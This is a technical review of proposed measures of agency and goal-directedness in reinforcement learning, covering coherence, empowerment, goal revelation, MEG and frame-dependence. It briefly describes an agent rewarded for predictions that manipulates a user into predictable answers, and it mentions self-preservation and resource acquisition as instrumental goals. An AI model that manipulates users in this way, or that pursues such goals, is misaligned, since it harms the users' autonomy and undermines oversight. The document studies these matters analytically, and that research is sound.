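Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and in each state the agent can stay or move to the other. Each of the four transitions has an independent uniform reward, and γ is close to 1. The agent should stay in A, stay in B, or keep moving back and forth, whichever has the highest average reward.

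| Policy | Share of reward functions for which it is optimal | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A, move from B | 0.354 | 1.42 |
| Stay in B, move from A | 0.354 | 1.42 |
| Always move | 0.292 | 1.17 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 |

Always staying has a coherence of 0 because one of the two states is almost certainly better to stay in, so an agent in the other state should move. The scores also depend on whether rewards belong to states or transitions. If they belong to states, always moving is never best either, because the average of two rewards can't exceed the larger one. The two policies that settle in one state then have a coherence of 2.

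Another proposed test covers only distant goals and excludes any reward along the way. Moving from A to B then implies that B is worth more than A, and moving back implies the opposite, so the policy that always moves is inconsistent. This test is stricter, but it would also rule out agents that value the trip itself, such as a commuter who likes the train ride.

For larger environments, the researchers estimated coherence with a classifier. They trained it to distinguish random policies from policies optimal for random rewards, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the estimated coherence is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives an estimated coherence of 4.

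The main experiment used 10,000 deterministic MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9. Every state had at least one action that kept the agent in place. To include sparse rewards, the researchers drew a number k between 1 and 40 for each MDP, gave random rewards to k of the 40 transitions, and set the rest to 0. They then solved half of the MDPs and assigned random policies to the other half.

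The classifiers were a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a small neural network. Neither had access to the rewards. The researchers compared three sets of features:

- the full policy, together with the transitions and the discount factor
- the number of steps from each state until the policy enters a loop, and the length of that loop
- the number of exits from the states the policy visits, and the number of states in which it stays put forever

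The number of states in which the policy stays put was the best single predictor, followed by the number of exits and then the distance to a loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points, and the neural network did not do significantly better than the logistic regression. Optimal policies stayed put in fewer states and passed through states with more exits. The researchers took this as weak evidence that optimal policies tend to keep options open.

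The design partly explains this result. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, because every state has an action for staying put. An optimal policy should stay put only where the reward for staying is high enough, as in the two-state example. The classifier may therefore mainly be detecting that random policies get stuck in poor states, which is a much weaker property than having a goal.

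The same classifiers couldn't distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. The two kinds of policy had almost the same distribution in these MDPs. This is not very surprising, because on average half of the transitions still had a reward under the sparse method. In record, the action gaps changed most when only one or two of the eight final states had a reward, and the experiment seldom used rewards that sparse.

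### Testing trained policies

A follow-up studied trained policies instead of exact solutions. It used Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place. The researchers used Q-learning, which learns action values from experience, to train 50 policies on random rewards that appeared only in terminal states and 50 on random rewards for every transition. They trained each policy for 1,000 runs.

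Here the classifiers could separate sparse from dense rewards. The best ones reached a loss below 0.2 on policies they hadn't seen. Guessing would give 0.69, assuming the loss was the usual cross-entropy. A graph neural network, which takes the connections between states into account, was the more reliable design. But the sample had only 100 policies, and the classifiers reached a loss this low only with the right settings and after enough tries, so some of their accuracy may be due to luck.

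The researchers then applied a group of successful classifiers to three new sets of policies. The first set had trained on Taxi's normal reward for 20,000 runs. The second chose its actions by tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves. The third consisted of the well-trained policies with 70 to 80 actions changed at random, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. As the researchers expected, the classifiers rated the damaged policies as less coherent.

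But the rating rose only until about 10,000 runs of training on the normal reward, then began to fall. This is a serious flaw, because a policy shouldn't look less goal-directed after practising the same task for longer. The researchers concluded that the classifier fails on policies trained for much longer than its examples, and that rating a model might therefore take about as much computation as training it.

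The method also fails when states never repeat. In the pole-balancing task, the angle and speed almost never repeat exactly, so random rewards for terminal states are effectively random everywhere. Dividing the positions into coarse cells would address this, but it was not tried.

### Why random transitions make actions matter less

Coherence was hardest to detect in environments with random transitions. In another test, the researchers drew each action's next-state probabilities at random, so almost any action could lead anywhere. They then solved for the optimal policy under 10,000 random reward functions. The most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times, and sparser rewards didn't make the distribution of optimal policies less even.

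If these MDPs also had 10 states and 4 actions, there were 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible policies. The test rules out that a few policies are heavily favoured, but it can't show that all policies are equally likely, because even if only a tenth of them were ever optimal, the most common would typically appear three or four times.

We can explain the even distribution by looking at what an action changes. If the agent can land in any of N states, the later part of an action's value is an average over all of them, and high values cancel low ones. When every set of transition probabilities is equally likely, the average differs between actions with a standard deviation of only

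(standard deviation of the state values) / √(N + 1).

With 10 states, this is 30% of the spread between states, falling to 10% with 99 states. An action that is certain to lead to one state involves no such averaging, so its later value varies by the full spread. The bias Gallow describes towards acts that leave less to chance depends on the same averaging.

The effects of a mistake also fade quickly, even if later actions don't deliberately correct it. A wrong action shifts the probabilities of the next state, but the next transition spreads them out again, and the difference made by the mistake shrinks by a factor of roughly √N at each step. If every state can follow every other, all actions are fully reversible, there is one recurrent class, and in the long run the state carries no information about the first action.

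The agent is then close to having γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts. With independent rewards for each state and action and γ = 0, every policy is equally likely to be optimal, so every policy has a coherence of exactly 1. In a rough calculation for 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, differences in expected immediate reward are about five times as large as differences in later value. An agent that ignores the future would therefore usually pick the optimal action, and its policy would show little sign of planning.

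A slightly weaker version of the same pattern appeared in random deterministic MDPs, where transitions are sparse because each action leads to one randomly chosen state. There is no averaging, but there are many shortcuts. With four actions per state, an agent can reach up to 16 states in two steps, so it can usually get to a good state soon after a mistake. In a chain of 100 states, returning to the far end takes up to 99 steps.

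*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that in an environment with n states and m actions, a deterministic optimal policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. The result holds for any fixed reward function that isn't constant, assuming all possible transition probabilities are equally likely. It covers a broad class of objectives, including ones with finite horizons.

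For 10 states and 4 actions, the result is 20 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of deterministic policies. A policy can carry that much information only if all policies are equally likely to be optimal. They are equally likely when rewards don't depend on the action's label, because swapping the labels of two actions in one state produces an environment that is just as likely as the original, and its optimal policy has the same two labels swapped.

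Harwood and colleagues average over environments for a given reward, whereas the coherence experiment varied the reward. Their theorem therefore doesn't explain why optimal policies vary so much within one random MDP. That variety depends on the weak link between actions and later values. The theorem does show that no one can tell from a policy alone, without knowing the environment, whether it is optimal or random, so any measure of coherence needs the transitions as well as the actions.

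### What share of reward functions is agentic?

In *Joar questions*, the mentor also asks what fraction of random reward functions are agentic, and what fraction of those written by people. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, answers the first part by comparing a function with an ideal one that combines curiosity and empowerment. If a function takes values from 0 to M, and we require it to be within ε of the ideal at each of n inputs, the share that qualifies is about

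(2ε/M)ⁿ.

With 2ε/M = 0.01 and n = 10, the share of reward functions that closely match the ideal one is 10⁻²⁰. The same formula applies to any target function whose values aren't close to 0 or M, including one that rewards an agent for staying asleep. The share is tiny because matching ten numbers closely is unlikely, not because of anything specific to agency. The count also excludes many shaped versions of the ideal reward, even though they rank all policies in the same order as the ideal reward does.

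Kapelko then argues that agency could emerge easily in training, because learning is fast in sparse problems. This argument relies on a convergence rate that holds when the best solution has few non-zero parameters. But a sparse reward function is one that is zero in most states, and a network may need many non-zero parameters to do well under it, so the argument gives no reason to expect agency from sparse rewards.

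### Chains, grids and small random environments

*Implementation*, a set of unreviewed working notes from 2026, compares several proposed measures in seven environments. Four are chains, in which the agent typically stays or advances, and three are grids, in which it can move in four directions. The rewards differ within each group. The notes combine some of the measures into two versions of a composite score for agency.

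| Environment | Empowerment | Mutual-information difference | Advantage gap | Composite, first version | Composite, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, terminal reward | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.489 | 0.410 |
| Chain, dense reward | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.531 | 0.449 |
| Chain, lottery | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.489 | 0.410 |
| Chain, progress | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.522 | 0.402 |
| Grid, goal | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.603 | 0.521 |
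| Grid, local reward | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.573 | 0.497 |
| Grid, cliff | 0.74 | 1.72 | 0.10 | 0.582 | 0.477 |

Empowerment is the same for every reward within a group because it depends on the environment's dynamics, not on the reward. The notes give no unit for the empowerment value of 0.74. It is probably a fraction of some maximum, because one-step empowerment in a grid with four moves and a 10% chance of slipping would be well over 1 bit on most squares.

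The mutual-information difference does vary with the reward, from 0.61 to 1.00 in chains and from 0.75 to 1.72 in grids. The notes never define it, and neither does *Metric of agency*, an earlier page by the same author that sets out the empowerment term and a STARC-based distance. We therefore don't know which two quantities it compares, or whether a high value means more influence for the agent, an earlier decision or something else. In both groups, the environment with the largest difference has the smallest advantage gap. This resembles the disagreement between information and action gaps in record, but seven environments and an undefined measure aren't enough to establish a pattern.

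The composite ranking is harder to defend. All three grids rank above all four chains, and according to the notes, empowerment is a dominant factor. Empowerment may dominate the score, but that reflects the weights someone chose. The lowest grid (local) leads the highest chain (dense) by only 0.042 in the first version, while grids lead by 0.24 in empowerment. If the score is a weighted sum and empowerment has a weight above 0.18, removing that term would put the dense chain above the local grid.

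The order also differs between the two versions. The progress chain is fifth in one and last in the other, and the cliff and local grids swap places. Adding bits, fractions and variances requires choosing a weight for each, and the notes contain no argument for one set of weights over another.

*Implementation* also reports results for random MDPs with 5 or 10 states, using 50 MDPs for each combination of size and reward distribution. None of these results include the mutual-information difference, so they offer no comparison between random and structured environments on that measure.

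The normalised variance of the optimal state values falls from about 0.6 with 5 states to about 0.4 with 10. According to the notes, this means the values are flatter and good behaviour is harder to find. But the figures look as if someone rescaled the values in each MDP to run from 0 to 1, then multiplied their variance by 4. Rescaling removes any information about how far apart the original values were, so this measure can't detect flattening.

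The normalised variance also falls automatically as the number of states grows. With two states, the rescaled values are always 0 and 1, and the normalised variance is 1. More states add values in between. If we draw the values independently from a uniform distribution and rescale them, its expected value is 0.56 for 5 states and 0.44 for 10. More than half of the reported fall could therefore be an artefact of the calculation.

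The "control advantage" column in the notes is also evidence against the claim that agency declines. This measure, which appears to be the gain from optimal over random play, rises slightly with the number of states under all three reward distributions, from 4.19 to 4.73 for uniform rewards. The rise fits the earlier explanation of random transitions, in which state values can be similar while good actions still earn more immediate reward at every step.

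In the random MDPs, the "one-step" control advantage (4.19) is almost equal to the full one (4.75). In six of the seven chains and grids, it is only 14% to 18% of the full advantage, and in the dense chain it is 73%. The notes don't define "one-step". If it means the gain from looking only one step ahead, then planning further ahead adds little in the random MDPs but accounts for most of the advantage in most of the structured ones.

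A separate horizon figure seems to show the opposite, since it is 59 out of 69 steps in random MDPs and only 6 to 8 in every structured environment except the dense chain. It may count the steps whose rewards contribute noticeably to the total. If so, it would be high wherever rewards keep arriving, even for an agent that never needs to plan.

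## Influence, goals and agency

Most of the measures so far describe influence. Agency, in the sense of goal-directedness, also depends on whether the actions serve a goal. Two simple cases show that a measure of influence can give a higher score to the less goal-directed of two systems.

### A random device and a predictable optimiser

In the record environment, a device that picks its actions by tossing a fair coin isn't pursuing anything, but its actions carry 3 bits of information about the final state, the most that any agent can transmit there. An agent that wants to end in 111 and plays 1 three times in every run always succeeds, but it transmits 0 bits because its actions never vary. Empowerment is 3 bits for both because it doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

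The successful agent transmits no information because its goal never changes. Suppose instead that before each run, someone gives it one of the eight final sequences as its goal, with equal probability. The agent then plays a different sequence for each goal, so anyone who sees the final state can tell which goal it had. The mutual information I(G; ξ) between the goal G and the trajectory ξ (the series of states in the run) is then 3 bits. Giving goals to the random device doesn't change its behaviour, so its I(G; ξ) is 0.

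Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the directed information from actions to trajectory splits into a part that the goal explains and a part that it doesn't:

I(A → ξ) = I(G; ξ) + I(A → ξ | G)

| Agent in record, with eight possible goals | Total | Explained by the goal | Not explained by the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random device | 3 bits | 0 | 3 |
| Always plays the sequence it wants | 3 bits | 3 | 0 |
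| Presses the wrong button 10% of the time | 3 bits | 1.59 | 1.41 |

A positive I(G; ξ) doesn't prove that a system has goals. A jukebox that plays any of eight songs on request has 3 bits of mutual information between the selection and what follows. Calling the selection a goal is an assumption that needs a separate test, such as whether the system returns to its course after a disturbance.

### Goal revelation and what it leaves out

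Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call I(G; ξ) goal revelation because it measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. In their model, a person pursues one of N goals while a robot that doesn't know the goal affects what the person's actions do. They compare goal revelation with the person's closed-loop empowerment over the whole trajectory and with the person's individual power, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's 2026 measure of how well the person could attain each goal.

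To calculate individual power, let C(g) be the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay if desired. Individual power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all N goals and ζ is at least 1. If the person can attain any of four goals with certainty, this is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds half the time, it is 1 bit with ζ = 1 and 0 bits with ζ = 2, so a larger ζ puts more weight on reliability.

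The main theorem links the three measures:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ empowerment

Here B is a minimum level of goal revelation that individual power guarantees. The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the states only through the person's actions. The last one holds because empowerment is a maximum over all policies, including the one the person follows.

The first inequality comes from imagining an observer who guesses the goal by checking which goal the trajectory attained. Let c be 2 to the power of individual power, divided by N. With ζ = 1 and no discounting, c is the average probability of success, and the observer guesses correctly at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are usually right, then gives

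B = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1),

where h(c) is the entropy of an event with probability c. If c is below 1/N, B is 0. With two goals and a 90% chance of attaining either one, B is 0.53 bits. If every failed attempt looks the same whichever goal the person had, the actual goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

The theorem assumes that everyone sees the full state, that the goal stays fixed during the run, and that the robot reacts only to the current state. The formula for B also requires that all goals be equally likely and that no trajectory attain more than one. When a person could reach several goals in turn, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first one reached. For example, if the kitchen and the garden are both goals, someone who walks through the kitchen to the garden is counted as reaching only the kitchen.

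None of the inequalities holds in reverse. Suppose the person has three steps and wants to enter one of four rooms. One robot locks the rooms but leaves the person a board of seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8³ = 512 trajectories and 9 bits of empowerment. Another robot freezes the switches and opens the rooms. The person can enter one of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or enter none, which gives 13 trajectories and 3.70 bits. Empowerment is higher with the switchboard, although the person cannot enter any room. Goal revelation is 0 bits with the switchboard and 2 bits with the open rooms.

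Goal revelation can also be high when every attempt fails. If someone swaps the controls so that aiming for either of two goals produces the other, an observer who knows about the swap can still work out the goal from the result. In the example with a 90% chance of success, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits after the swap, but the person never gets what they want.

The same thing can happen in parity. Suppose each of the two earlier parity agents, the planner with a fixed plan and the agent that looks at the memory before its last action, is equally likely to want a final digit of 0 or 1. The planner plays 0 twice and then the digit it wants. If we set the first action at random, the planner succeeds only half the time, while the agent that looks always succeeds. Goal revelation is 1 bit for both, because the planner's last action still shows which digit it wanted. B is 0 for the planner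 and 1 bit for the agent that looks, so only B, the measure based on attainment, reflects the difference in skill.

When an agent reveals its goal is also a poor indicator of when the outcome is decided. In last-choice, an agent that wants to end in 1 might play 1 from the start, which reveals its goal at the first step, or play at random until the last step, which reveals it only then. The last action decides the outcome in both cases.

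For goals that overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another lower limit that needs only two averages from records of behaviour. One is P, the share of runs that attain the goal the person was pursuing. The other is K, the average number of goals a run attains, intended or not, so K/N is the success rate expected by chance. Goal revelation is at least

P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)].

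With four goals, if people attain the one they want 90% of the time and a run attains 1.2 goals on average, the limit is 1.15 bits out of a possible 2. The formula is also positive when people succeed less often than chance, so anyone using it has to check whether they succeed more often than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend it for monitoring how much power a system's users keep, but not for training the system, because training on a measurement can corrupt the measurement.

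The paper also reports a simulation of 1,000 random one-step environments, each with 50 starting states. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and B 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and B did so in 41.8%. The paper compares this agreement to a coin flip, but two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the measures agree fairly well. However, the test favoured agreement because every outcome was one of the goals and no environment had swapped controls.

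### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Goal revelation requires an agent whose goal can vary. For an agent with one fixed goal, we can instead measure how much knowing the goal helps us predict its actions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

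The method starts with a utility function, which plays the same role as a reward function. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, it finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies form a range of models, from an agent that ignores the utility to one that maximizes it, and none assumes more about the agent than its level of success. MEG is the score of the model that best predicts the observed actions:

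MEG = max E[Σ log₂ (model's probability of the action / probability under uniform choice)]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and the average is over its actual behaviour.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model predicts the same rate. MEG is then 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.) Because the method covers every level of success, doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score.

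MEG ranks the two test cases correctly. The random device scores 0 for any utility function, because no model predicts coin tosses better than uniform guessing. The agent that always plays 111 scores 3 bits, the maximum for three binary actions.

The MEG score can also be split by step. If the reward is for ending in 1, or for 111 in record, an optimal agent's scores in bits over the three steps are 1, 0, 0 in first-choice, 0, 0, 1 in last-choice and parity, and 1, 1, 1 in record. These match the action gaps along an optimal run only because those gaps are all 0 or 1. An optimal agent also gets a full bit for a choice where the gap is 0.001, so MEG measures how consistently an agent pursues a goal, not how much reward depends on its choices.

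An agent that always gets the lowest possible utility scores as high as one that always gets the highest, because they are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying the score by −1 when the agent does worse than random would separate the two. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions, so comparing tasks of different lengths requires some adjustment.

If we don't know the utility function, we can try a class of them and take the highest score. The result then depends on the class. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for wanting cheese, since it finds the cheese only half the time, but 1 bit for wanting to be on the left. If the class is broad enough to include a reward for each action the agent takes, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, and so would a rock if we counted staying still as its choice.

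### Knowledge without control, and control without knowledge

Pursuing a goal usually requires knowing something about the world, which suggests that knowledge might be a better sign of agency than influence. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft, shows that knowledge and influence can come apart completely:

- An agent sees a random string of n bits, but its actions do nothing. It knows the string perfectly and has zero empowerment.
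- An agent never sees the string, but can set an unrelated display of m bits to anything it likes. It has m bits of empowerment and zero information about the string.
- An agent sets a digit to 0 whatever its value was, then predicts that the digit will be 0. Its prediction is always right, although it never learned the original value.

The last case shows a risk of rewarding accurate predictions: an agent can make the world easier to predict instead of learning about it. In Csaky's example, a language agent makes a user's answers predictable by forcing the user into a narrow set of options.

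In an exact calculation with a 4-bit string and an 8-bit display, an agent that maximized empowerment spent its time on the display. When it then had to use the string, it succeeded in 1 of 16 cases, no better than guessing.

These constructions work because what the agent knows is unrelated to what it controls. When the two are related, control can require knowledge. In the earlier XOR example, an agent could choose the end state only if it first saw the random bit. Csaky proves more generally that if two possible states require different actions to reach the same target, an agent that can't tell them apart can't be sure of reaching it.

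*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves the earlier result that an optimal policy carries n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For example, with two states and two actions, learning which of the four policies is optimal rules out three quarters of all possible environments.

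The proof depends on showing that ties between policies are negligible. The difference in value between two policies is a smooth function of the transition probabilities, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing an environment in which one policy does better than the other.

How much an observer can learn from a policy depends on what they already believe. For the formula to hold, they needn't treat all transition probabilities as equally likely, but relabelling the actions must not change their beliefs. Suppose we already know everything about a corridor with ten squares except which end has the cheese. The formula gives 10 bits for an agent with two actions, but we can learn at most 1 bit from its policy, because only 1 bit was unknown. The four environments also fall outside the theorem's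 typical case, because they contain many ties. In first-choice, for instance, every policy that takes the correct first action is optimal.

The result distinguishes an optimal agent from a random device, since a policy chosen without regard to the environment carries no information about it. But the result doesn't show where the information in an optimal policy came from. A machine following a table of optimal actions that someone else worked out would have a policy with just as much information. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about what form a world model inside the agent would take.

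### Distance from an ideal agent

Kapelko scores a reward function directly, instead of an agent's behaviour. The paper defines an ideal agentic function as a weighted sum

α × curiosity + β × empowerment + γ × mesa,

where the mesa term stands for the objectives of mesa-optimizers, which are parts of a trained system that pursue goals of their own. The score is the STARC distance between a reward function and this ideal, so shaping and positive scaling don't affect it. The main argument for this ideal is that Kapelko could classify six common instrumental goals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, as forms of curiosity or empowerment.

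The paper doesn't give values for the weights or calculate a score, but a small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose an agent makes one choice between a cave that contains something new, a hall that offers many options, and its home, which offers neither. Three reward functions each give 1 for a different place and 0 for the other two. To standardise a reward function, we subtract its average and divide the result by its Euclidean length, so distances between standardised rewards range from 0 to 2.

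| Reward for | Ideal is curiosity only | Equal weights | Ideal is empowerment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 0 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Hall | 1.73 | 1 | 0 |
| Home | 1.73 | 2 | 1.73 |

Depending on the weights, the cave reward is perfectly agentic, as agentic as the hall reward, or much less agentic than the hall reward. If we could also choose the mesa term freely, we could make the distance 0 for any reward function. The distance is mathematically sound, but it measures similarity to a stipulated target, and Kapelko accepts that other work may redefine that target.

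The signs are also unclear. In the paper, an agent minimizes the sum, but the empowerment term is not negated, so an agent that followed the formula literally would try to reduce its options. Reversing the sign of the ideal would change a distance of 0 to 2.

The STARC distance also doesn't match the ideal of curiosity, because STARC compares fixed rewards in an MDP, while curiosity rewards prediction errors, which change as the agent learns. To keep the reward fixed, the state would have to include everything the agent has learned. Kapelko argues that an agent's history can't be broken down into Markov states, which makes it hard to see how to apply STARC at all.

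Even with these problems fixed, the score would measure what an agent wants rather than whether the agent acts to get it. An agent that wants to be at home and overcomes every obstacle to get there is clearly pursuing a goal, but with equal weights its reward function is as far from the ideal as possible.

### Does agency depend on the frame?

Every measure in this section needs a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, such as a list of goals, a class of utility functions or an ideal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from an existing account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Judging each of these requires a further choice:

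- where to draw the boundary, for example whether a stick is part of the person holding it
- which variables to include when tracing the causes of an action
- what makes a goal meaningful, since a rock could count as having the goal of rolling downhill
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting, since a fixed rule can produce different actions for different inputs.

Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame, and conclude that a system has agency only relative to one.

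The random device shows that such choices can matter, because moving its boundary changes the directed information without changing anything physical. If we count the coin as part of the device, its actions carry 3 bits of directed information to the states of record. If we count each toss as something the device observes before it acts, the directed information is 0 because the tosses determine its actions.

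This supports the claim that we must state a frame before measuring agency, but it doesn't show that all frames are equally good. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but they also suggest that we could select frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. If that works, the choice isn't arbitrary. For example, they point out that any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that is zero everywhere. MEG gives that explanation a score of 0 because it predicts nothing.

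The argument's conclusion is also stronger than its premises support, because two plausible frames can disagree about some systems without disagreeing about all of them. A thermostat may count as an agent in one frame and not in another, while a person counts as an agent in every plausible frame. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

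*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to infer from a system's behaviour whether it is better described as a device or an agent. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. The method gives the two kinds of description equal prior probability and uses Bayes' rule to update on the observed behaviour. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally short. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because the goal of winning is much shorter to state than a list of the network's weights.

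But more data can't settle every case. In the most general version of the method, shorter computer programs have a higher prior probability. We can then also describe any agent as a device by adding a program that works out the best action for its goal. If that program is k bits long, the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2ᵏ to 1, however long we watch. The value of k depends on the programming language.

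Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalises devices for computing time. But their model doesn't count the time agents need to calculate the best action, so almost everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a larger penalty for complicated goals, such as doubling the length of each goal's description in the prior. The size of that penalty is another choice that the observed behaviour doesn't determine.
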